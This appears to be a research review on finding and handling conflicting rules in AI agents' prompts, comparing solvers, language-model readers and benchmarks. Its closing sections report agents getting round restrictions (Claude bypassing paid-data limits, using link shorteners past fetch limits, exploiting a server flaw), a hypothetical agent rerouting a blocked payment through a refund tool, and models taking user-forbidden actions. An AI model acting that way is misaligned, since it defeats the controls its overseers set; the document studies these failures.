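Vernie and Grabmair caution that a correct result in one case is only weak evidence that the whole encoding is correct. If R5 is encoded with 40 days instead of 14, it still blocks the furniture payment on 10 June, so an author who looked only at that case would approve it. A payment on day 20 would reveal the mistake. Cases just inside and just outside each limit are therefore more useful than typical ones.

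AWS's service checks the rules using both cases and a review of the text. According to AWS, a "fidelity report" breaks the source document into numbered statements and links each formal rule to the statements that support it. It also scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. This should help a reviewer find sentences that have no corresponding rule.

The company then tests the rules. A person can write a question and answer with the expected result, or the solver can generate a scenario from the rules for a person to judge. Bayless and colleagues explain that if a written question gives the wrong result, the fault may be in the rules or in the translation of the question into logic, but a generated scenario is already in logic, so any fault must be in the rules.

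If the models translate a question differently, the service can show two interpretations and a scenario where they differ. AWS also warns that a "valid" result covers only the parts of an answer that the service translated. In its example, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for a fake note, the service may find the claim valid.

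### When translations agree on the wrong reading

Translations may agree with one another and still all be wrong. R6 has a third reading, in which a purchase counts towards the month printed on the invoice rather than the month of payment. If no translation adopts that reading, the solver never produces a case that tests it. Ten translations that use the calendar month of payment would agree, but all would be wrong if the company meant the invoice month.

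Research on exam questions suggests that models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Using models from different companies helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from one developer, or with the same architecture, agree more often when both are wrong. It also reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so better translators would make fewer errors but might share more of those that remain. When Habib and colleagues added a judging model from another family to their back-translation check, the two models together missed four of the 31 errors, while the original model alone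 missed five.

A single model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, 50 per question in each run, and found that agreement was only a weak sign of correctness. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question matched, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones would get more of these questions right.

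Multiple-choice tests probably overstate the problem for formulas, since there are many more ways to write a wrong formula than to pick a wrong option. But an unclear phrase in a policy often has only two or three plausible readings, which makes formalizing it more like answering a multiple-choice question.

Disagreement between models is worth keeping. In the same research, at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but voting can discard a correct minority answer. When a rule is ambiguous, voting can also produce a reading that the company never chose. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that some sentences have no single formula that matches them. Showing the competing readings to the rule's author avoids both problems, though some disagreements will be ordinary mistakes, like the one in the gym case.

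### How reliably people review rules and cases

All these methods may end with a person's judgement, and evidence suggests that this judgement is unreliable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of formal constraints guaranteed that one team would win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose the correct answer from three options 45% of the time. They leaned towards approval, doing well on constraints that worked but usually misjudging those that allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

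Participants familiar with formal methods were more accurate but also tended to be overconfident. Presenting the constraints as indented English or as a decision tree, instead of as a formula, made no significant difference. This is a problem for back-translation, which relies on reviewers noticing what is wrong with a rule when they can read it in English.

Participants had to consider every plan the constraints allowed, which is harder than comparing one rule with one sentence. Reviewers may do better on the simpler task. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people trained in temporal logic, a logic of events over time, translated formulas into English fairly well but had more trouble translating English into formulas. But to notice a conflict, a reviewer has to predict how several rules will interact, which is close to what the game required.

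Less is known about verdicts on sample cases. Vernie and Grabmair did not test their stories on lawyers or separately check that each story matched the case the solver had found. The airline study covered one policy, and its reviewer both read rules and ran tests, so we can't tell which of the two helped. Given the bias towards approval, it seems sensible to ask rule authors to decide a case themselves before showing them the encoding's result.

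Reviewing the formal rules also takes time. Bayless and colleagues ran their translator on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules. At one minute per rule, a reviewer would need about three working days to read them all once, without considering how they interact.

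## Having a language model look for conflicts directly in the prose

A company can avoid translation errors by giving a language model the original English rules and asking which of them conflict. The model can read the whole policy at once or compare the rules two at a time, which would take 15 requests for the invoice agent.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, compare rules in pairs, as part of a system that merges skills by different authors. For each pair, their prompt asks a model for one of four labels:

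- Hard: the rules contradict each other in situations where both apply.
- Soft: the rules compete or leave the reader unsure, without a strict contradiction.
- Redundant: the rules have the same meaning.
- Compatible: both rules can stand.

The model also returns a confidence score and a short reason. Under these definitions, R1 and R5 are a hard conflict, while "be concise" and "be thorough" are a soft one.

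### Conflicts that reading can reach

A language model can find goal conflicts without a table of incompatible actions. It already has background facts that someone would have to write down for a solver, such as that a computer under repair can't run jobs, and it can infer that getting a sign-off means contacting the director.

*Arbiter*, the checker for system prompts, gives an example from Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. One rule requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, and another limits output to fewer than three lines. On a task with ten tool calls, the agent can't obey both. A solver could catch this only if the translator realised that explanations take up lines and that most tasks need several calls.

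Having a model read the prose directly also helps when a word's meaning is unclear. In its privacy policy, TikTok denies sharing personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising" but also describes sharing information with business partners for purposes that include advertising. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged this pair as a contradiction, and Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) accepted it in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* because "advertising" might include the behavioural kind. A solver's answer would depend on how the translator defined the word. A model can show a reviewer both passages and point out the ambiguity, though it may instead pick one meaning without mentioning the other.

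### No guarantee and no complete search

A language model's report that a policy has no conflicts is a judgement, whereas a solver's finding of no conflict covers every situation the formulas describe. If the model read the whole policy at once, nobody can tell which combinations of rules it considered.

The experiment by Aryal and colleagues shows how much such a search can miss. They gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the privacy policies of ten popular apps, and ran each model once with a short prompt and once with a detailed prompt that defined a contradiction. The four combinations of model and prompt reported about 120 contradictions, and two researchers accepted 18 of them. Fifteen of the 18 came from only one combination, and no contradiction turned up in all four, so a fifth combination would probably have found more.

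Most of the reports were wrong even with the detailed prompt, which raised the share of correct ones from 9.1% to 26.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 17.1% to 25.0% for Gemini. With the short prompt, a model wrongly flagged WhatsApp's policy for naming an Irish company as the service provider in Europe and a US company as the contact for privacy questions. The researchers counted borderline cases as errors, which lowers these percentages. Two older tools that rely on fixed patterns did worse on the same policies. One reported five contradictions, all false, and the other rejected all five.

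Very long documents make a complete search even harder. In *LLM-Based Detection of Policy-Regulation Conflicts in Philippine Financial Compliance*, Yamzon, Garcia and colleagues compared 323 internal company policies with four regulatory manuals, the longest of which ran to 1.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A search program first retrieved passages related to each policy, and the model then looked for conflicts between the policy and those passages. If the search program misses a relevant clause, the model cannot find the conflict.

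Yamzon and colleagues tried two ways of retrieving passages. About 62% of the reported conflicts were correct with the simpler method and 63% with one that organises the manual into a tree of summaries. The exact percentages match 18 correct out of 29 and 19 out of 30, so each may be based on only about 30 reports. The tree method used about 23% less text in its prompts and gave answers more faithful to the sources, but the expert judges found the simpler method's answers easier to read. At this accuracy, a compliance officer would dismiss more than a third of the reports, which may be acceptable because the alternative is to read the manuals.

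### How well models detect planted conflicts

Researchers need to know where the conflicts are to measure how many a model misses, so in *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added conflicts themselves. They started with 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, each with requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o wrote requirements that contradicted existing ones, such as "at least 10 sentences" in a request for exactly five, and human annotators corrected its work. The researchers added one contradiction at a time, which produced 864 requests with one conflict each. Each model answered yes or no when asked whether a request contained conflicting requirements.

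The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of conflicts a model catches with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. The first column of scores covers conflicts within one kind of requirement, such as two length limits, and the second covers conflicts between kinds, such as a required phrase and a required tone.

| Model | Within one kind | Between kinds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
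| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.7% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.7% | 74.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.3% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.2% | 57.7% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.9% | 45.7% | 43.8% |

A program that answered "yes" every time would average about 66%, so a score in the low seventies is poor. A model can also score well despite raising many false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88.5% on five of the nine types of conflict, which is what a model would get by catching all 100 conflicts and flagging 26 of the 100 requests that had none. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek-R1 would have raised about eight false alarms in 100.

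The test is easier in one respect than checking an agent's policy, because all the requirements apply to the same piece of text. The model never has to work out whether two conditions can hold at once, as it would for R1 and R5. The annotators also rewrote any conflict they found ambiguous, such as a limit of 150–200 words alongside a request to be "brief". The benchmark therefore doesn't measure performance on vague pairs, where a language model reading the rules should have its greatest advantage over a solver. The models tested are at least a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

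### Detecting a conflict without mentioning it

He and colleagues also had six models carry out the conflicting requests. With one or two conflicts in a request, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning a conflict 97.5% of the time, although it had scored well when asked to look for conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it mentioned a conflict in only 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36% of cases, and in the other 9% it chose a solution itself and told the user.

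*Arbiter* argues that the agent that resolves a conflict cannot also detect it, because the judgement that lets a model work around contradictory instructions also keeps it from detecting them. The results from He and colleagues support the narrower claim that the same model can often detect a conflict if that is its only task. A company may therefore need only a separate check rather than a different model.

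Telling the working model to look for conflicts first is less satisfactory. With such an instruction, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96 of 100 conflicting requests, up from one without it, but also on 40 of 100 requests that had no conflict. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 84 and 22 respectively. False alarms are more disruptive in a working agent, where they interrupt users whose requests had no conflict, than in a check before deployment, where they take a reviewer a minute or two.

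### What the 152 findings in *Arbiter* contain

*Arbiter* reports 152 findings in the system prompts of three coding agents. Few are known to be conflicts, and one finding on OpenAI's Codex CLI was an empty section heading. Models read each prompt in turn, with instructions to note whatever they found interesting. Each also received the earlier models' notes and was told not to repeat them. Ten models produced 116 findings on Anthropic's Claude Code, two produced 15 on Codex CLI, and three produced 21 on Gemini CLI. The models rated 41 of the findings "curious" and 14 "alarming". Model fees came to $0.27, excluding one model covered by a subscription.

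The first version of the paper, in March 2026, named human review and agreement between models as safeguards. A correction in October withdrew both claims, because nobody had recorded which findings were correct and the models were not allowed to repeat one another's findings, so they could not confirm them.

The paper cites outside evidence for one finding, but that evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Gemini CLI lets users save preferences, but when a conversation grows too long, the agent compresses its history into a form that has no field for them, so the preferences disappear. No single instruction is wrong, and comparing modalities would not reveal the problem. The paper treats a bug report from Google as independent confirmation, but that report concerned an infinite loop in the compression system, and Google's fix did not address saved preferences. The report shows that the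 compression system had problems, not that it lost preferences.

A more structured analysis of the Claude Code prompt divided it into 56 blocks and compared them against fixed definitions. It identified 21 problems:

- four direct contradictions
- 13 cases of the same rule repeated in different words
- two unclear priorities
- two hidden dependencies between rules

All four contradictions involve a to-do list tool that the agent must "ALWAYS use" in general and "NEVER use" while saving code changes or proposing them for review. Many readers would treat the narrower ban as an exception to the general rule.

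According to *Arbiter*, a program could have found 20 of the 21 problems by comparing scopes and modalities, once someone had labelled the blocks. Finding the other one required understanding what the tools do. In planning mode the agent may not use its file-editing tools, and another rule forbids it to edit files through the command line. If a third rule requires a change to a file, the agent cannot make it, so the three rules conflict jointly, as R1, R2 and R3 do.

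### Sorting pairs of skill rules

The SkillFusion study has better evidence on accuracy, because people judged a sample of pairs. A model first splits each skill into single rules and notes each rule's type (such as format or tool use) and when it applies. A filter then keeps only pairs of rules that share a type and have overlapping conditions. Since that filter can discard real conflicts, the full system restores pairs whose type or condition is uncertain, pairs where one rule always applies, and pairs with very similar wording. If the model's confidence in a pair's label is below 0.65, the system prompts it again to reconsider the label sceptically.

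Huang and colleagues compared three versions on 300 pairs, 60 of which human judges had marked incompatible. They measured cost on a separate set of 5,216 pairs.

| Pairs the model reads | Conflicts found, of 60 | False alarms, of 240 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that pass the strict filter | 36 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Those, plus the restored pairs | 50 | 9 | 1.8 |
| All pairs | 55 | 24 | 7.6 |

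In the middle version, 85% of the alarms were correct. A company should expect a lower figure, because conflicts are much rarer in practice than in this sample, where one pair in five was incompatible. In five spreadsheet skills with 160 rules, the system labelled 193 (2%) of the 9,488 pairs across skills as hard or soft conflicts. If 2% of pairs really conflict and the error rates stay the same, only about 31% of alarms would be correct, which is close to what Aryal and colleagues found with their detailed prompt.

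Only three of those 193 conflicts were hard. Across all three collections of skills in the study, the system found seven hard conflicts and 239 soft ones. A solver would miss most of the soft ones, because an agent can satisfy both rules to some degree, but a company may not want to read about 239 competing preferences.

The system also resolves the conflicts it finds. If two contradictory rules apply in the same situations, a model chooses which has priority and writes the choice into the merged skill, without input from either author. False alarms are therefore harmful, because they lead the system to rewrite rules that were never in conflict. In one test, the version that read all pairs preserved 72% of the original rules, compared with 90% for the version with restored pairs.

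### Reading and solving on the same rules

*Translation Titans, Reasoning Challenges* (Fazelnia, Mirakhorli and Bagheri, 2024) compares the two methods on the same 55 software requirements, which contain 15 known conflicts, four of them involving three or more requirements. GPT-4 first looked for the conflicts by reading the requirements. It then translated them into logic, and the solver Z3 searched for minimal sets of requirements that could not all hold together.

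| Method | Conflicting pairs, of 11 | Larger conflicts, of 4 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reading | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 translating, then Z3 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

One of the larger conflicts resembles the invoice agent's. An administrator must approve transactions, approval requires access to a database, and the administrator may not have that access. The translation instructions helped the solver by making GPT-4 use one word for "allow" and "permit", which prevents some of the naming errors that hide conflicts. The researchers had also added three of the four larger conflicts themselves. The solver still missed three pairs, so translation probably hid some conflicts here too.

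GPT-4 is now old, and a more recent test suggests that weak reasoning is no longer the main limit. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compared a solver with language models on 832 sets of clinical rules, each paired with a safety property that the rules might break. The solver and a leading model both found all 612 violations with no false alarms. A small model, Qwen3-8B, found 602 but gave 17 wrong verdicts, all on items made artificially hard. The solver took 3 milliseconds per item and the leading model took 5.9 seconds.

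Those rules were already formal, so neither method had to deal with unclear English or missing facts. The rule sets were also small enough for a program to try every input or explore every reachable state. No published study seems to compare reading and solving on an agent's prose rules with current models, though a company would need that comparison. The available evidence suggests that the two methods differ roughly as follows.

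| | Model reading prose | Solver searching translated rules |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Frequent when real conflicts are rare | Mostly from translation errors and missing facts |
| Missed conflicts | Vary with the model and prompt | Those that translation hides, and those outside the search |
| Joint conflicts | Possible when the model reads the whole policy, impossible in pairs | Found if the formulas include the necessary facts |
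| Cost | Cents for one prompt, more for all pairs | Very low per check, after the cost of translation and review |
| Explanation | A reason in plain English, which may be wrong | The conflicting rules and a witness, in formal terms |

### Combining the two

A company can have a model propose conflicts and then test them with a solver. Suppose a model reports that R1, R2 and R3 of the six invoice rules conflict. The company then has to translate only those three rules, and the fact that the director signs only when asked, into formulas, and a reviewer can check four formulas carefully. The solver would reject many false alarms, but it can't find a conflict that the model missed.

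Requiring both methods to agree also misses real conflicts. Suppose reading finds 83% of them, as in the SkillFusion audit, and a solver finds 79%, the share of pairs in which both rules might be translated correctly. If their errors are independent, both methods find about 66% of conflicts, and at least one finds about 96%. Requiring agreement therefore suits a company that wants a short, reliable list, but a company most worried about missing a conflict should review every report from either method.

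A concrete case can replace the solver. Along with its claim, the model has to supply a situation, such as the dates of the furniture invoice. A short program can then try every payment date and confirm that each one breaks R1 or R5. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* tested the models' examples by running the rules on them. Every example from the leading model showed a real violation, as did 93.1% of those from Qwen3-8B.

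*LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (Chen, Babikian and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate both example data and a program that checks the data against requirements on text. An example that passes a correct checker shows that the requirements can all be met together. If no example passes, the requirements may still be compatible, because the model may have failed to generate one that meets them.

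The solver can also run before the language model. Yan and colleagues used a solver to select pairs of rules and then tested each pair on concrete requests, at an estimated cost of $286 for finding the requests and judging the responses. In the dialysis requirements that Hall and Eiers checked, the solver flagged a rule about blood pressure in the machine falling below its lower limit. Another rule requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so the first rule never applies if the second is met. An engineer has to decide whether the first rule is a mistake or a sensible precaution, and a language model given both sentences could explain the question in plain English.

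## What agents do when their rules conflict

No check catches every conflict, so a deployed agent will sometimes be unable to follow all its rules. In tests by He and colleagues, models usually carried out contradictory requests without comment, but the researchers had planted those contradictions. Yan and colleagues used their system, WIRE (Witnessed Intra-policy Rule Evaluation), to look for conflicts already present in published agent prompts and record which rules the agents broke.

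### How WIRE builds tests from a prompt

WIRE first picks out the passages of a prompt that set standing rules and keeps their exact wording. The two rules in the earlier refactoring example are rule 3 (refactor code that needs it) and rule 9 (leave the code alone if the requested feature already exists).

Next, WIRE rewrites each rule as one or more clauses in a restricted form of Python, each with a condition, a modality and an action. Rule 9 becomes separate clauses for checking whether the feature exists, leaving the code alone and telling the user. The 276 rules in the six prompts produced 560 clauses.

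A program then makes 30,944 comparisons between clauses from different rules. It filters them by topic and modality and passes the rest to a solver, which finds that the conditions of rules 3 and 9 can hold at once. Two requirements can also conflict. For example, WIRE treats demands for two different styles as incompatible because a reply can have only one style, but a reply can usually contain two required pieces of text. After these steps, 170 pairs of rules remain.

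WIRE turns the solver's values, such as "code needs refactoring: true", into a realistic request by searching public collections of chatbot conversations and software changes. If both rules already apply to a request, WIRE uses it unchanged. Otherwise it adds a few words to a request, or writes a new one if that fails. For the refactoring pair, it took the description of a real change ("Refactoring title code") and added a request for a feature to format titles automatically. A language model then checks that both rules apply before the agent acts. This process produced 1,402 witnesses.

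GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and MiniMax-M2 received these requests with the original prompt in place, except that the ChatGPT and Gemini Diffusion prompts were each tested on only one model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each response alongside the English text of both rules and judged whether each rule still applied and whether the agent had followed it.

The planned five runs per request would have given about 23,400 runs, but only 13,335 count towards the main results. In the others, a rule no longer applied by the end, the model refused, or the judge had nothing it could assess. A rule might stop applying, for instance, if the agent looks at the code and finds that the requested feature doesn't exist.

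### Which rules the agents followed

In the refactoring example, agents followed both rules in 34 of 120 runs, only the refactoring rule in 26, only the rule against editing in 25, and neither in 35. The overall split was similar. For each prompt, the table gives the split and the number of rule pairs that WIRE kept as possible conflicts.

| Prompt | Rule pairs | Pairs kept | Runs judged | Followed both | Followed one | Followed neither |
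|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2,346 | 33 | 2,616 | 25.6% | 52.2% | 22.2% |
| OpenHands | 1,081 | 39 | 4,659 | 52.3% | 34.3% | 13.4% |
| Lovable | 630 | 60 | 4,719 | 23.3% | 41.8% | 34.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 66 | 4 | 83 | 37.3% | 44.5% | 18.1% |
| Gemini Diffusion | 465 | 12 | 526 | 45.8% | 51.1% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 3,240 | 22 | 732 | 32.8% | 51.0% | 16.3% |
| All | 7,828 | 170 | 13,335 | 35.4% | 42.1% | 22.5% |

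OpenHands and Lovable supplied 70% of the judged runs, so the totals mostly describe those two prompts.

The last column is the most worrying because it shows that the agent followed neither rule in more than a fifth of runs. The conflict forced it to break one rule, but it could still have followed the other.

Results also varied by model. With the Lovable prompt, MiniMax-M2 followed both rules in 35.9% of runs. Llama 4 Scout followed both in 10.8% and neither in almost half. With the Manus prompt, GPT-5 did best, following both rules in 32.4% of runs and neither in 11.1%. All four models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably break fewer rules.

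In these runs, the agents answered in a single reply. Three of the models also ran the Manus and Lovable prompts with tools that returned canned results. For Manus, tools raised the share of runs that followed both rules from 26.0% to 40.0%. For Lovable, that share rose only slightly, from 20.0% to 22.5%, and the share that followed neither rule also rose slightly, from 37.2% to 39.7%.

There was no general tendency to favour the earlier or the later rule. With the Gemini Diffusion prompt, the model followed only the earlier rule in 45.8% of runs and only the later one in 5.3%. With the ChatGPT prompt, the figures were 9.3% and 41.7%. Nobody reran the tests with the rules in a different order, so the content of the rules, rather than their order, may explain both results.

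### How much of the failure comes from conflict

Agents broke at least one applicable rule in 64.6% of the judged runs. This figure does not measure the harm caused by conflicts, as Yan and colleagues warn.

Many of the 170 pairs of rules probably do not conflict. Whenever the judge recorded that an agent had followed both rules, either the rules were compatible in that situation or the judge was wrong.

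The judge was sometimes wrong, since a human rater agreed with only 84.2% of its labels. If every run had followed exactly one rule and the judge had got 15.8% of its compliance verdicts wrong at random, it would have recorded about 13% of runs as following both rules and 13% as following neither. Such errors could account for part of the 35.4%, but most of it probably comes from compatible rules.

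Two rules in the ChatGPT prompt show how compatible rules can pass the solver. One requires the agent to generate an image without asking for clarification, unless the image includes the user. The next requires it to ask for a photo if the image does include the user. The two rules never apply to the same image, but WIRE kept the pair because one message can ask for two images, such as a view of the Eiffel Tower and a portrait of the user in front of it. An agent can follow both rules by generating the view and asking for a photo for the portrait. GPT-5 did this in some runs. In others, it asked unnecessary questions about the view or wrote out portrait prompts instead of asking for a photo. Those failures count toward the 64.6%, even though no conflict between the rules caused them.

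The experiment also has no control group, such as pairs of compatible rules of similar difficulty or each rule on its own, so it can't isolate the effect of conflict. The compliance rates in *Harness-IF*, the test of coding agents described at the start, provide a rough substitute. If a model follows each rule independently at those rates (72.1% to 85.9%), it breaks at least one of two compatible rules in 26% to 48% of runs. For rules that go against what models do unprompted, the range is 38% to 56%. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but lapses unrelated to conflict could account for a large part of the 64.6%.

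The requests were also designed to make both rules apply, so the results don't show how often an agent would face such requests in normal use.

### How common the conflicts are

The 170 conflicting pairs make up about 2.2% of the 7,828 pairs of rules. For Lovable, the share is 9.5%. Yan and colleagues call conflicts sparse because they divide the 170 pairs of rules by the number of clause comparisons, which gives 0.55%. A rule with three clauses and another with four produce twelve comparisons but can count as only one conflicting pair.

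The true rate could be lower, because some of these pairs are compatible, or higher, because WIRE may have missed some conflicts. The audit of 80 rejected pairs was too small to rule out a miss rate of up to about 3.7%. At that rate, WIRE would have missed about 280 conflicts among the 7,658 rejected pairs, more than the 170 pairs it kept.

### Following a stated ranking

Ranking the issuers of rules helps only if the agent respects the ranking. Models learn in training to prioritize a system prompt over a user's message and a user's message over a tool's output, but this ranking can't resolve conflicts between rules in the same message. To address this, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, assigned each instruction a number and told models to follow the lower-numbered instruction when two conflict.

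The test has 853 tasks. About half are small programming problems with twelve style instructions, some of which conflict, such as instructions to indent with two spaces, four spaces or tabs. The rest use instructions from 46 real agents, plus conflicting instructions that a language model added. A model passes a task only if its output follows every instruction that isn't overridden and, for code, works correctly.

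The best of thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. A single mistake fails the whole task, so these rates understate how often the models follow each instruction. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the programming tasks, which average six winning instructions each. If its errors were independent, it would have followed each instruction about 92% of the time, since 0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61. An agent that faces only one ranked conflict should therefore succeed much more often than the models did on the full tasks.

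Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of conflicts while keeping the number of winning instructions the same, a comparison that WIRE lacks. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points for a small Qwen model and by 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 between tasks with no conflicts and tasks with up to eleven. So conflicts seem to make rules harder to follow even when the prompt states which rule wins. Part of the drop may come from longer prompts, since each overridden instruction adds text.

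GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the programming tasks with reasoning switched off and 60.9% with reasoning effort set to high. A company that reduces its agent's reasoning to save money may also make the agent worse at handling conflicting rules.

The way a prompt expresses the ranking also affects accuracy, although it shouldn't. Replacing the ranks with scores, where the highest score takes priority, lowered accuracy on programming tasks by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, though some other models improved. Changing each score by up to three, without altering the order, reversed the pass or fail result on at least 8% of tasks for five of the six models tested. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of those reversals.

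The ranks were random, so the higher-ranked instruction was often no more sensible than the lower-ranked one. If a company ranked R5 above R1, the model could infer the reason, which might make the ranking easier to follow.

### When saved memories and skill files disagree

Often nobody has ranked the sources at all. Many agents have a memory, in which software saves notes about a user's preferences and past work, as well as skill files with a company's procedures. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when the two disagree, using 52 scenarios of four kinds:

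- **Facts.** Memory gives the address of an old server, and the skill file gives a new one.
- **Format.** The user prefers one-sentence confirmations, but the skill file requires a report of at least 300 words.
- **Procedure.** Memory and the skill file give different commands for clearing a cache.
- **Permission.** The user has forbidden database migrations without approval, but the skill file requires the agent to migrate at once if it detects a mismatch.

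Three open models ran each scenario three times. The table shows how often the models followed the skill file when rules conflicted, first with no ranking and then with an instruction that skill files take "absolute and total precedence".

| Model | Facts | Format | Procedure | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
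| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |

Without a ranking, the models did not consistently follow either source. They differed most in the permission scenarios, where Llama 3.3 70B took the forbidden action in 97% of runs, whereas GPT-OSS-20B refrained in 72%.

The ranking worked fairly well for the two larger models. Pandey's summary gives their remaining disobedience rate as 3–10%, but the detailed results range from 0 to 17%. The smallest model still followed memory in most scenarios about facts and procedures.

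The ranking also had the side effect of increasing how often GPT-OSS-20B took actions that the user had forbidden, such as deleting accounts, from 28% to 90%. The instruction didn't mention safety or permissions. A company might add a line like this to settle disputes about server addresses and not realise that it also overrides its users' prohibitions. These results come from only 13 permission scenarios, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

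The evidence that order matters is weaker. When the skill file came last, next to the user's request, models followed it more often in all six combinations of model and scenario that involved facts or procedures. Pandey calculates that this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But across all twelve combinations, including format and permission scenarios, models followed the skill file more often in seven, less often in three and equally often in two, which could easily be chance.

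In 89% of runs, the model did not mention the conflict. In 876 of the 887 runs where a model acted by calling a tool, it wrote no text. These figures may overstate the problem, because the tool call was the whole recorded output in those runs, while a working agent usually reports to the user after its tools return. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model that often stopped to ask, and it did so in 31 runs without the ranking and 11 with it.

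### The language of the prompt

A faithful translation of a prompt allows the same behaviours as the original, so translating can't create or remove a conflict in the strict sense. It may still change which rules an agent follows. *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) tested this with the Claude Code prompt that *Arbiter* analysed. Gemini translated the prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish, while the users' messages stayed in English.

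One test covered the ban on using the to-do list tool while saving code changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 respected the ban in every trial with the English prompt, but never with the Mandarin prompt. After Mason rewrote the ban as a list headed "Disabled", Haiku respected it in Mandarin too. The paper reports that a Gemini model ignored the ban in English and respected it in Mandarin. However, that model scored zero in every language in a later experiment in the same paper, so the contrast between the two models is doubtful.

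Mason also removed sections of the prompt one at a time and measured how well Haiku followed the instructions overall. Every removal made compliance worse in English, but most removals improved it in Spanish. For example, removing the rule against giving time estimates lowered the average score by 0.140 in English but raised it by 0.078 in Spanish, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proposed explanation is that commands carry a different social force in Spanish, so a long series of them seems to come from competing authorities. To test this, Mason rewrote three of about eleven commands in the Spanish prompt as statements of fact, such as "Status: available". The average effect of removing sections in pairs then moved from +0.010 to −0.055, closer to the English pattern.

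The evidence for this explanation is thin. The results on how rules interact come from one prompt and one model, with three trials per test, and no native speaker checked the translations. The paper also doesn't test whether the difference between English and Spanish is larger than chance would produce. Haiku graded its own answers on some of the 22 tests, but one passage puts the number at 7 and another at 18. Still, a company that translates its agent's prompt should rerun its behavioural tests in the new language.

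### When the policy engine blocks the agent

In all these experiments, the model decided which rule to break. A policy engine removes part of that choice. Moffett and Sloman consider "required but forbidden" a less serious conflict, but whether that holds depends on what the agent does after the engine refuses an action.

They assumed that automated managers are "well behaved" and always carry out their obligations. They recognised that people may refuse a duty, but assumed the same of people to keep the analysis simple. They wrote that a more detailed analysis would have to explore the difference between human and automated managers.

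The assumption did little harm in the software of 1993. A backup program with a duty to copy files at 1 a.m. tries to do so, and if the guard blocks it, the program has no other way to make a backup. A language model can work from the duty's aim and try other means. Suppose the engine blocks the furniture payment on 10 June. R1 is still in the agent's prompt, so the agent may try to send the money through the refund tool. An agent that pursues its duty more faithfully has more reason to look for a way round the block. The guard would stop that attempt only if R5's encoding also covered refunds.

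Agents sometimes work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models, including two of this type. In one, Claude bypassed a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In the other, it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. In the remaining two, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

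Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

These cases show that a capable model doesn't always stop at a limit, but not how often it stops, because Anthropic was describing examples of unintended behaviour rather than counting every blocked attempt. They also don't establish that conflicting rules were a cause, since the four categories describe what Claude did and none refers to a conflict. A task that needs some data and a restriction that withholds it resemble a requirement and a prohibition, but a single task is not a standing rule, and an agent may treat a technical limit as an obstacle rather than a prohibition.

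Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it not only blocks the action before the tool runs but also ends the task and alerts a person.

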